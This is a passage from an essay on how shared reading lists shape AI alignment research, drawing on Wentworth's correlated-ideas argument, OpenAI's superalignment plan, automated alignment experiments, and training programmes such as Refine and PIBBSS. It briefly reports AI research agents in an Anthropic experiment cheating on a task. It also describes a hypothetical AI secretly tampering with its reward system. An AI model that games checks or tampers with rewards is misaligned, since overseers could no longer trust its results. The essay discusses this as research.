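Shared premises can also help people develop an unusual idea. A defender of the LessWrong post that praised Epoch for creating its own culture gave the example of scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors). Researchers in that area like having places to compare ways of using language models to help reward other models. They could not get far if they had to start every conversation by proving that the whole strategy wasn't doomed.

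This is a good argument for letting groups share premises, but it doesn't require everyone in the field to share the same ones. It would support one reading list for people who work on scalable oversight and a different one for people who want to halt AI development. However, one reader of the post had become a little less keen on having many schools of thought, because they had come to think that some of them only add confusion.

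### Untrained newcomers are not independent

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) that people who have not read the canon would mostly make the same mistakes. Critics of shared reading usually assume that these mistakes would vary widely.

Some people thought that alignment donors should act like venture capitalists, who know that a few investments will earn more than all the rest combined but can't tell in advance which ones. Donors should therefore fund nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research. Wentworth replied that this strategy works only if the bets are uncorrelated, and that newcomers' ideas are correlated.

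Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". That AI might interpret another AI's internal workings, look for problems in its plans, or help people design a safe system. People who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Those with a more theoretical background often reinvent a method in which the AI infers what people want from what they do. Wentworth also started with an idea of this kind.

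If 75% of newcomers from machine learning do start with the same idea, two chosen at random would share a starting idea at least 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Suppose a donor funds 20 of these newcomers, and each idea has a 10% chance of working. If the 20 ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If 15 of them are versions of one idea and succeed or fail together, the donor has in effect funded only six independent ideas, and the chance drops to 47%.

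Wentworth thought that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. Relevant experience shortens this, and five years of work on neighbouring problems had saved Wentworth three or four years. Philosophers also seemed to progress unusually fast. Researchers progress more slowly when they focus on the details of one approach and rarely argue with people who see the problem differently. Wentworth had taught about a dozen people at MATS that summer, using exercises meant to speed up the process, and believed that newcomers could become useful in much less time.

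Wentworth called all of this subjective and tentative, and the numbers are impressions rather than counts. But the claim is plausible, because machine learning courses also give students a shared reading list. Someone who has spent years solving problems by training models will naturally think of training another model. An applicant who has never opened *Superintelligence* has usually still read the same things as other applicants from the same kind of department. Economists or biologists might start with different ideas, but nobody has counted those ideas either.

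In the best-known reply, Evan Hubinger said that nobody yet knew how to make any of these ideas work, but that they were reasonable directions for someone who wanted to solve the problems involved. Hubinger thought newcomers underestimated the size of the ideas, presenting them as solutions to alignment when they were "entire research topics unto themselves". One newcomer reported having learned this from one of Wentworth's exercises and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky.

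Wentworth would want training to help newcomers drop the idea sooner, whereas Hubinger would want it to show them how much work the idea needs, and they might then spend a career on it.

Other readers worried that experienced people reject ideas too early. One pointed out that perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work. If so, a field that abandons each idea as soon as somebody finds a possible flaw will end up with many undeveloped ideas and no solution. Another, Quintin Pope, thought alignment researchers dismissed useful ideas too quickly, often for wrong reasons, because it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments.

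Wentworth answered that any new domain will bring surprises, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. A newcomer may reply that one particular failure is unlikely, without seeing that it belongs to a large class of failures. Wentworth also agreed that nobody can prove an idea will fail in a pre-paradigmatic field, but thought most people should still leave unpromising ideas alone. One or two people might work on each so that the field's bets are less correlated. Philip Kitcher's argument about dividing scientific work leads to a similar arrangement, although somebody has to decide which ideas are unpromising.

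Radford Neal, another commenter, suspected that the field may need someone who can see that a standard objection is mistaken. Neal thought newcomers were less likely to see this if a mentor had told them the objection in person, because it is easier to question a paper and persist with one's own idea. If so, a reading list is a safer way to pass on the field's objections than an apprenticeship. Wentworth replied that mentors should give little feedback on whether an idea is right, so that newcomers learn to find the flaws in their own plans instead of deferring to the mentor.

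### What happened to the "bad idea"

In July 2023, ten months after Wentworth's post, OpenAI adopted a version of the most common idea among newcomers as its main plan for controlling AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years to solve the problem. It also invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". Many of them presumably started with the idea that Wentworth wanted newcomers to get past.

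OpenAI did not carry out the plan as announced. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, but in 2026 Bowkis and colleagues still called the idea behind the plan "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence.

Some of the field's research works. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in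 parallel, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The best method also worked on mathematics problems (0.94) and partly on programming (0.47), but it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model with its own production systems. The copies also cheated: on the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

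The experiment also produced some evidence about how identical training affects a group. In one version, Anthropic gave each copy a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. In another, the copies had no assigned starting points and made much less progress. Wen, Qiu and colleagues sorted the copies' ideas into 11 families of methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* and found that the copies without starting points soon concentrated on a few of them. A vague starting point was enough to prevent this, although every copy had the same training. Even the copies without one scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, so a very uniform group can still do well if its members are capable and can check their results.

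Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared a newer model with people who had more experience. They recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten kinds of bad behaviour in the study, such as deception and flattery. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a way of training the behaviour out of a small model. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The AI did no better when it started from a human idea than when it chose its own direction.

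Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an equal contest. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the study counts against the view that an experienced person's sense of direction is always useful. The AI researchers also shared a reading list, because before each run four AI "librarians" surveyed the earlier research and all five AI researchers working on the problem read the same survey. The variety of their ideas declined only slightly, and their scores kept rising. Common reading did not stop them from making progress when they could find out within hours whether an idea had worked.

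Much alignment research has no such test. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments, which AI can increasingly design and run, from conceptual work, such as deciding what "aligned" should mean and how to measure it. Conceptual work is harder to automate because progress is hard to verify. The third type is engineering to make a particular system safer, and an AI doing this work can pursue the wrong goal if people have chosen a poor measure.

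Bowkis and colleagues think that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Human reviewers would catch the mistakes they know how to recognise and miss the others. AI systems with the same training might also make more correlated errors than human researchers do. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new model is safe, and all rely on the same account of why models behave as they do. If there is a one in five chance that this account is wrong, which would make the papers worthless, an eleventh paper based on it would not reduce that risk.

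Opinions on the whole plan were still far apart in late 2026. In *The Curve Bends You*, published that October, Zvi Mowshowitz called having AI do the "alignment homework" something people had warned against since before 2017, and complained that it now seemed to be what the AI companies intended. Joe Carlsmith had argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people should try very hard to do it despite the many ways it could fail. Hubinger, who had defended these research topics in 2022, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*

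### Using the canon as a filter

If the field had used Wentworth's list as an entrance test in 2022 and turned away anyone who would not give up an idea on it, it would have lost people who could have helped with the experiments of 2026. Wentworth did not propose such a test, and wanted donors to pay for newcomers' training. But a commenter describing how funding worked at the time said that promising people willing to learn could usually get a few months' support, while someone interested only in an idea on the list would need "a really great argument".

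OpenAI's decision does not prove that Wentworth was wrong, because it was not an independent judgement. The company described superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and chose leaders from that field, so it may have liked the idea for the same reason that so many newcomers did. The successes so far are on problems with a clear score, so they don't address Wentworth's main objection, which was about problems without one. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compared people who want AI to solve alignment to the client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A client who doesn't understand the subject cannot tell whether the expert has done the job, and so cannot reject bad work.

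Several readers disagreed. One replied that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. Another pointed out that if people cannot recognise a good solution, they will fail with or without AI. A third thought that if today's researchers could solve alignment given much more time, they could probably also solve it with the help of many AIs of roughly human ability.

All of these replies assume that some people will understand alignment well enough to judge the AI's work, and Wentworth's own advice was to become one of them. This is a strong reason for training newcomers, whether or not the idea most of them start with is sound, but a weaker reason for excluding people. A newcomer who knows the standard objection and still wants to pursue the idea has gained what the reading can offer, and may be the person who finds the flaw in the objection. Turning that person away saves little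 time and makes the remaining group more likely to share the same errors.

### How much correlation is good training worth?

Training can make each person more accurate while making everyone's errors more alike. Whether a group gains from it depends on the group's size, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people are estimating the year a technology will arrive. Untrained people's errors have a variance of 100, so they typically miss by about ten years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.02. Training cuts the variance to 25, so they typically miss by about five years, but it raises the correlation to 0.3 because everyone has learned the same assumptions.

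When the errors of n people are correlated, the variance of their average error is s²(r + (1 − r)/n). This comes to 2 + 98/n for untrained people and 7.5 + 17.5/n for trained people.

| People in the group | Error variance, untrained | Error variance, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 11.0 |
| 15 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 7.7 |

The average of five trained people's estimates is much more accurate than that of five untrained people. The two groups are equally accurate at about 15 people, and beyond that the untrained group is more accurate, though only slightly at first. With 25 people, the untrained average typically misses by about 2.4 years and the trained average by 2.9. For a single person, training reduces the typical error by five years.

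Wentworth's claim matters here because it concerns the 0.02 correlation assumed for the untrained group. At any size, the untrained group's variance cannot fall below 100 times the correlation between its members' errors, and the trained group's cannot fall below 7.5. The untrained group can overtake the trained one only if its correlation is below 0.075. If untrained people's errors correlate at 0.1, because most of them took the same machine learning courses, the trained group is better at every size.

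A rise in correlation is not always harmful, either. In the table, training teaches people new errors, which raises the shared variance from 2 to 7.5. Suppose instead that it left the shared variance at 2 and reduced only the individual variance, from 98 to 17.5. The correlation would still rise about fivefold, to 0.10, because shared errors would make up more of the remaining variance, but the trained group would be more accurate at every size. Critics therefore need to show that the reading adds shared errors, not just that it makes people more alike.

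A mix of trained and untrained people can do better than either kind alone. If there are ten trained and 15 untrained people, and the errors of one group are unrelated to those of the other, the trained people's average has a variance of 9.25 and the untrained people's about 8.5. The midpoint of the two averages has a variance of about 4.4, lower than for 25 people of either kind. This advantage shrinks if the two groups share errors, for instance because both rely on the same news reports.

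The example leaves out any bias that affects the whole group. If the reading makes everyone's estimate ten years too late on average, that adds 100 to the average squared error of a trained group of any size, which is more than any difference in the table for groups of five or more. Cotra's forecast may have had this kind of effect on people who adopted its date. Training can also remove a bias that most outsiders share, such as expecting technology to keep changing as slowly as it has before.

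Researchers argue, run experiments and correct one another, which is easier when they have a common vocabulary. A model that only averages their separate estimates leaves this out. Some tasks are also impossible without training, so an untrained group would have no answers to average. But training takes time that people could have spent on research, and a group searching for flaws may need only one person who hasn't learned to overlook them.

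Nobody has measured these variances or correlations in AI safety, so we don't know where the crossing point is, or whether there is one. But the number of people judging each question varies greatly. Perhaps only a handful of people can assess a particular technique for supervising AI, and making each of them more accurate is probably worth some added correlation. Hundreds of people have a view on when AGI will arrive. Their individual mistakes already largely cancel out, so training them all on one more forecast could easily do more harm than good.

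## Can people share a curriculum without sharing its conclusions?

If common training makes people more accurate but also more alike, one response is to keep the training and change how people use it. People in AI safety and related movements have proposed several practices. Some limit copying among people who have read the same texts, others encourage readers to question how the texts frame a problem, and a few change the reading list itself. The evidence that these practices work is thin and comes mostly from the people who recommend them.

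### Reporting what one would think alone

*Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) recommends keeping track of two views on a disputed question: an independent impression, and an "all-things-considered" belief that also takes into account what other people think and how far to trust them. Aird tries to report impressions even when people with more expertise disagree, to say which kind of view is being reported, and to base decisions on the all-things-considered belief. For example, Aird found it plausible that a permanent dystopia was more likely than human extinction. Few people who had thought a lot about such risks seemed to agree, so Aird gave the idea less weight when choosing what to work on, but still sometimes told people about the original impression.

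The practice is meant to stop a cascade by keeping listeners from counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, two forecasters with separate evidence for 70% should together arrive at 84%. But if the first reports 70% and the second, having heard this, reports 84%, a listener who treats the reports as independent will count the first forecaster's evidence twice and arrive at about 93%. If the second forecaster also reports 70%, the listener will correctly arrive at 84%.

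The idea came from the same circle as much of the canon. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Yudkowsky suggested the name on the blog Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed. In 2009, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that rationalists separate their impressions, based on evidence they had checked themselves, from their other beliefs. Robin Hanson liked the proposal but doubted that the two were sharply distinct. Someone who looks up a fact in an encyclopedia is taking another person's word for it, whether they looked it up just now or dimly remember doing so years ago.

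Readers of Aird's post worried that people would mix up the two views. A person may accept a colleague's opinion to make a decision and later forget that they never checked it. One reader suggested that people whose main contribution is their opinions should make a habit of focusing on arguments and partly ignoring testimony, even though this makes their beliefs less useful for their own decisions.

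Keeping the two views separate also doesn't address errors in a shared text, because Aird's definition excludes deference to other people's authority but not reliance on their reasons.

### Saying whom one relies on

Sam Clarke suspected that few people who give a date for advanced AI have worked it out for themselves, and that everyone's knowledge of the subject might come from the same ten or so people. So in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke asked people to say whose view they were relying on and how, and to ask others how they had reached their views. One of Clarke's sample answers is "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", because Ajeya Cotra seems to have thought about the question most. Another is "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to". In a third, the speaker has spent 30 minutes putting new numbers into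 Cotra's model and reached a median of 2030, but does not know whether all of the model's assumptions are right.

A listener can use these answers to judge how much new information each speaker adds. Someone who defers to Cotra adds none, while someone who changed the numbers adds some judgement but keeps any error in the model's structure.

One reader described an example of the problem Clarke had in mind. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this reader that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The reader questioned a couple of them further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so deferring to him had worked, but anyone who treated the dozen opinions as independent forecasts would have been far too confident.

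People can only name the deference they notice. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears a forecast along with technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them when it was mostly the speaker's reputation. A third described "anti-deference", in which people reject a claim because a known sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made it. A list of trusted names, like the one from Clarke's survey on deference, would not reveal these effects. Researchers might detect them with a proposed experiment in which they ask people for a probability, show them somebody else's estimate, and then ask again to see how far they moved.

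A forecaster put similar advice into practice in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay about planning when nobody knows when AI will transform the world. The forecaster gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The forecaster explained in a footnote that, to avoid a cascade of deference, these figures were somewhat closer to the forecaster's own view than to one that took other people's views into account. Taking those views into account would have made the forecast a bit wider and its median later. The forecaster also found the two views hard to separate because both had formed through talking to many people. Anyone who adopts the numbers without reading the footnote will expect this automation slightly sooner than the forecaster does after considering other people's views.

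### Answering before reading or talking

In the cascade model, Carol ignores her own evidence because she has seen what Ann and Bob chose. If all three wrote down their answers before comparing them, nobody's evidence would be lost. *EA Concepts* similarly recommends that people in group discussions share their first impressions, even if they have since changed their minds, so that everyone can learn from each person's private experience.

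BlueDot has participants read and write before they meet, which protects them from being swayed by the most confident person in the group but not by a mistake in the text. To limit the text's influence, they would have to write something before reading it. In *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, Akash (2022) similarly advises newcomers to try out naive ideas before they have read everything, because some kinds of ideas come more easily then, and other people's ideas are hard to ignore afterwards.

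Writing first helps more when people's naive ideas are more varied. If Wentworth is right that about three-quarters of newcomers from machine learning start with the same idea, writing first will preserve little variety among them. It would be more useful for an economist or a biologist, because the reading might otherwise replace their first thoughts.

In the last unit of BlueDot's governance course, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, participants write down what they have come to believe in the past few weeks and what they now believe less strongly. Unless they kept notes, they have to recall their earlier views from memory. Answers collected before the first reading would be a better baseline, though not a neutral one. BlueDot says its strategy course is for people who have already read some essays and concluded that the companies building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well.

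### Treating a frame as a model

Several of the traps Akash describes concern framing. New researchers hear that alignment has two parts, outer alignment, which means giving a system the right goal, and inner alignment, which means making sure the trained system pursues that goal. They set out to solve both without realising that this division is only one model of the problem. Akash advises them to treat what they read as claims, to notice when they are relying on the same frames as everyone else, and to consider that a text they can't follow may be badly written or wrong.

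This division is open to dispute. Many people assume that a loss function, the formula that scores a network's output during training, should express the goal developers want the network to have. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares the loss function to a chisel, which can shape a statue without resembling one. On this view, developers do not need a formula that captures human values, and trying to build one gives the AI a reason to exploit the formula's flaws.

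Another alignment researcher calls the division an excellent starting point but describes a case where it is misleading. In this case, an AI becomes better at predicting its rewards because it realises that secretly tampering with its reward system would increase them. Its inner alignment has improved by one definition, but its developers would be horrified.

These critics show that people can learn a frame thoroughly and still reject it. But they were experienced researchers, and there is no sign that telling newcomers to question frames makes them do so. Geoffrey Miller replied to Akash that people who have had a career in another field are less likely to defer to authority figures, but may believe that understanding that field would clear up alignment researchers' confusion. Another reader asked whether Akash's advice, which includes not spending years on a degree, would make people productive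 or only make them resemble current researchers.

### Attacking one's own plan

Wentworth's exercises at MATS in 2022 trained people to look for errors. One method Wentworth recommends is "builder/breaker", in which one person proposes a plan and another looks for a way it could fail. In the Alignment Game Tree, a group proposes solutions, breaks them, patches them and then tries to break the patches. The aim is to keep people from settling on the first idea that sounds right. Wentworth found that people are less attached to their first idea when they have a second or third in reserve.

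Participants also spent two days training a "shoulder John", an imaginary Wentworth whose objections they could predict, and a third day training an imaginary Yudkowsky. Jan Kulveit warned that people need to keep such advisers at a distance from their own thinking. Kulveit thought that having an imaginary Yudkowsky had led many researchers to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's categories, and that this had probably harmed alignment research on average.

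Wentworth answered that the exercise used an imaginary adviser to keep the mentor's views separate from the participant's own. Participants did seem to keep their own opinions. Several times, when Wentworth disagreed with a participant, the participant replied that the imaginary Wentworth had already made the same objection. But Kulveit was worried more about categories than opinions, and a person can disagree with Wentworth while still describing the problem in Wentworth's terms.

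Wentworth's tentative impression, based on the quality of participants' project ideas, was that the programme had saved the median participant about three years. Because Wentworth was the judge, ideas that seemed better could mean that participants had become better at finding flaws or that they had learned what Wentworth likes. Ratings from judges with a different view of alignment could help show which explanation is right.

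BlueDot has participants do a simpler version of the exercise. After writing a plan for what to do next, they ask a "red team" for the strongest argument that it is wrong. For this, BlueDot suggests their discussion group, their friends or Claude. The discussion group has read the same texts, and many participants will consult the same AI model, so a friend from outside the course may be the most likely to raise a new objection.

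### Critics on the syllabus

Another way to expose a shared error is to assign each important text with its best critique, so that readers see flaws they would all have missed. At least one participant in Ngo's original course wished it had included more counterarguments.

BlueDot Impact's governance course now assigns opposing texts on several questions. In the unit *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, participants read nine texts, including a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies and a draft treaty from MIRI. They choose a way to restrain AI development, or defend continuing without restraints. They then test their choice against an essay by Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence and one by Belrose arguing that a pause would backfire. Afterward, they write roughly a page on where they stand and whether their view has changed since an earlier unit.

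In BlueDot Impact's exercise *Face off*, participants compare a moratorium on the most advanced AI with continued progress under international verification. The same team wrote both plans and recommends continued progress, so BlueDot also assigns MIRI's own case for a shutdown. This is a sensible precaution, because people who reject a plan may leave out what its supporters find most convincing. Participants can also reject both plans if they name a premise that the plans share and say what follows from rejecting it. The exercise does more than any other in the course to make people examine a shared framing.

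Elsewhere in the course, BlueDot Impact builds the framing into the task. *Exercise: Governance Under Acceleration* asks participants to assume that an intelligence explosion has begun, find where their favourite proposal would fail first, and try to repair it. They consider slower progress only towards the end. *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* opens by stating that "should we be open?" is no longer a live question, then asks participants for a position and the strongest argument against it.

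Several university teachers have assigned the best-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that both utopians and pessimists tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. Aalborg University requires students to read the essay and applies it to Danish policy, on the reasoning that Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology but may need new institutions if it isn't. Henry Farrell's draft syllabus for policy students, *The Political Economy of AI*, begins with *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and an article Farrell co-wrote describing large AI models as cultural and social technologies. That article makes it harder for students to see the subject as a contest between those who expect fast change and those who expect slow change.

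Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) introduces the Harvard course by noting that people disagree about how large AI's effects will be and whether they will be good or bad. Barak writes in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* about being glad to teach a mix of scientists, engineers and law students outside the "SF bubble". The students wrote their own versions of a model spec, a document that sets out how an AI should behave. Barak, who also works at OpenAI, thought their discussion might inform future changes to the real one.

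A syllabus may include critics only as tokens. In BlueDot's unit on slowing AI, the two critics come last, and one of them wrote *Superintelligence*, a book warning about the risks of AI. In the newest outline of BlueDot's strategy course, "Examining the objections" comes late in the fourth of five units, after participants have studied three ways AI could cause a disaster. By then, many will probably read an objection as something to answer.

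Teachers also tend to choose critics they find reasonable. In an online discussion about the quality of such criticism, one participant said they wouldn't know what a course could do with opinions they considered actively bad, other than report them. They thought the interesting discussions started once people accepted at least a vague possibility of serious risk. A teacher who chooses critics this way will assign only those who already accept that possibility, which is the premise that most needs questioning.

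Discussion can narrow views too. In an exchange about *How educational courses help build fields*, a course organiser said that open discussion was sometimes less valuable, and preferred specific prompts that help people reach a conclusion. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* tells groups led by facilitators to expect a mix of expertise and viewpoints, and promises participants help in developing their own perspective, though whether they get it depends on the facilitator.

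Weeks of argument barely changed the views of participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, so an hour of debate in class is unlikely to change many minds. But a debate could still be useful if it taught people an objection they would otherwise have missed. Organisers could check by asking them, some months later, for the best argument against their own view.

### Different readings for different people

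A critic whom everyone reads becomes part of the shared reading list. Suppose a core text contains a flaw that each critic has a 30% chance of having noticed. If ten groups all read the same critic, there is a 30% chance that at least one group learns of the flaw. If each group reads a different critic, and the critics noticed or missed the flaw independently, that chance rises to 97%, though a group that learned of it would still have to persuade the others.

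Some teachers vary the reading within a class. In Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A*, a 2025 course on AI safety and alignment, students preparing for debates chose from a list of suggested papers or proposed their own. In another university class, in January 2026, discussion leaders read both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, while the other students could choose one. In 2026, BlueDot's strategy course offered a choice of four threats to study: concentrated power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. People who choose their own reading may pick whatever they already agree with, so a teacher who wants variety might do better to assign the texts at random.

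Organisers could also give each group a different list, but copying an existing one is easier. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (Landes, 2026) explains that local groups can run their own versions of BlueDot's four courses largely without permission. Using the same courses probably makes the groups more alike. In the earlier example, ten groups of ten people were equivalent to about 6.9 independent people. If a common syllabus raised the correlation between groups from 0.1 to 0.3, they would be equivalent to only 3.1.

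Varied readings may also make a course worse for the people taking it. *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals* describes a six-week course built around a single book. The participant who wrote it had expected a wide range of texts but came to prefer the single book, because each week built on earlier chapters and the shared reference point improved discussion. The participant concluded that for newcomers, "depth often matters more than breadth".

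If different groups study different books, each reader can study in depth and there can still be variety across the field. Somebody would have to design several good courses, and people from different groups would have less in common to discuss. But an organiser who assigned groups to courses at random could compare their views afterwards to find out how much the reading changes what people think.

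### How much should people work out for themselves?

Forming one's own view takes time. One of Aird's readers argued that when a doctor prescribes medicine for a minor ailment, for example, checking the doctor's reasoning is not worth the trouble. Aird agreed that people should specialise, with some studying which problems matter most and others learning how American politics works. It would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed view on every question that affects their choice of career.

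When forecasters' errors are correlated, adding more people to an already large group improves its forecast very little. Suppose 1,000 people each spent 80 hours studying when AGI will arrive, for a total of 80,000 hours, or roughly one person's career. If their errors correlated at 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 5.0 independent forecasters. Fifty of them would be equivalent to about 4.6, for a twentieth of the effort.

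Another reader argued that people should often act on their own impressions, not just report them. If everyone acts on similar all-things-considered beliefs, they may all prepare for the most likely scenario and neglect the others. People also understand their own reasons better and may find work based on them more motivating. Aird replied that skills also matter. If Alice and Bob each think a different problem is most important, but each is much better suited to the other's, both may do best by working on the problem the other favours. The community could still spread its efforts deliberately. The reader answered that this requires somebody to know how many people already work on each problem.

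Relying on specialists also requires knowing who they are. In *Trusting experts*, Gregory Lewis defended "modesty", or giving great weight to expert opinion. Oliver Habryka agreed with much of this in principle, but thought that people who apply it naively will do badly unless they think rigorously about how others came to their opinions. They can do that only if others say where their opinions came from, as Clarke proposed. A community of 1,000 loses little if 50 people study a question and the rest openly cite them, but if the rest repeat the answer as their own, a newcomer will count 1,000 opinions.

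## Do programmes that look for outsiders produce new approaches?

Several programmes have looked for people who might approach alignment differently and have paid them to try. Nobody seems to have run the exact experiment that a forum member suggested in 2020, in which capable outsiders would think about AI risk before learning the field's concepts.

### Refine

Refine was a "research incubator" that Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture, a London start-up, from August to October 2022. Shimi wanted more conceptual researchers, who try to devise solutions to alignment or clarify its basic ideas instead of running experiments. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he argued that no existing approach looked like a full solution. He also thought that hard scientific questions are usually solved with evidence from many different approaches, not by one genius.

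Shimi blamed the lack of variety partly on mentorship. Newcomers picked up useful knowledge from established researchers, but also their "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of. For example, someone whose mentor divides alignment into outer and inner alignment will probably look for a solution to each part, and may never ask whether the division is a good one. Shimi thought MATS had this drawback because it trained people to work on established agendas.

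He saw two other obstacles. Many newcomers wrongly believed they had to read all the earlier work, master mathematics and philosophy, or know machine learning. Those who started alone got almost no feedback.

Shimi chose participants first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and last for their understanding of alignment. He took five people, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of effective altruism, paid for the programme, but Shimi did not publish the cost.

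Before the programme began, participants read five posts by Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. The posts took different views of alignment, but all five writers were established in the field, and three were also among the five most assigned writers in Ngo's 2021 course.

Participants then spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone could come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas and discussed each one with Shimi, looking at its assumptions, limits and what might be worth keeping even if it was wrong. Participants kept working on an idea if the discussion turned up a way to improve it, and otherwise wrote it up and started on another. Shimi acted as a "generalist" mentor, someone who can see merits and faults in almost any approach, in the hope of passing on fewer assumptions than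 a specialist would.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the result 0 out of 5, because none of the five participants had come away with a radically different research agenda. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

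Refine was more successful as ordinary training. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers thought the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem, but others were less complimentary, and some participants had worked on alignment before.

Shimi gave three explanations for the failure. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were alike in many ways and there was no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He had also not selected strictly enough for people who could generate ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with the strain of independent research. Finally, he thought participants should have begun by looking for holes in existing accounts of alignment and surveying current research.

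That last remedy would give participants more of the same training. It makes some sense, since people who don't know the existing approaches can't tell whether theirs is new. But it would also expose them to more of the assumptions that Refine was meant to avoid.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions left the hardest question, what must be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this might be sensible if there were plenty of time. But he had his own plan for working on the question, and he thought other people were better at building the field. He planned no further cohorts.

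### What five people can show

None of Refine's five participants developed a radically different agenda, but five people are too few to tell us much about whether its method can work. If each had a 10% chance of developing one, there was a 59% chance that none would. A programme would need 22 such participants to have a 90% chance of producing at least one. The result does make a very high success rate unlikely, because if each participant had a 50% chance, all five would fail only about 3% of the time.

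Even these figures are based on the assumption that the participants were independent, but they had the same mentor and the same reading. If Shimi's questions steered all five in similar directions, a larger cohort might have done no better.

Shimi also assessed Refine only a few weeks after it ended, whereas Wentworth thought most newcomers needed about five years to reach a plausibly useful idea. There was no comparison group either. If five similar people at MATS would have produced no radically different agenda, Refine did no worse than the kind of training it was meant to improve on.

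The evidence about recruitment is stronger, because Shimi could see who had applied. To recruit people from outside the community, a programme will have to advertise outside it.

### Researchers from other sciences

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has done more of this. Its three-month fellowship pairs researchers who study brains, ecosystems, economies and other complex systems with mentors from AI alignment. The first round, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors and paid $3,000 a month. About five fellows came from philosophy, about four from neuroscience, and about four from physics and complex systems. The rest included two economists and about three biologists. Before the fellowship they spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, so they too started with the field's concepts.

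PIBBSS judged that between six and ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. One project, for example, examined how well people could resist an AI that tried to corrupt their thinking. The organisers were less satisfied with how much the fellows published by the end. They suspected that academic careers encouraged fellows to aim for papers, which take longer than forum posts. Many fellows also knew too little machine learning to connect their ideas to current AI systems. Although PIBBSS recruited widely, it attracted few people from legal theory, political theory or sociology.

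The 2023 round had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Nora and Dusan, who ran it, reported that the fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. One fellow drew on earlier research on predatory army ants to study what groups of AI models might do that a single model could not. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed changing tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them. His changes would make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including those too large to insure. Someone trained only on the field's usual reading would have been unlikely to produce these ideas.

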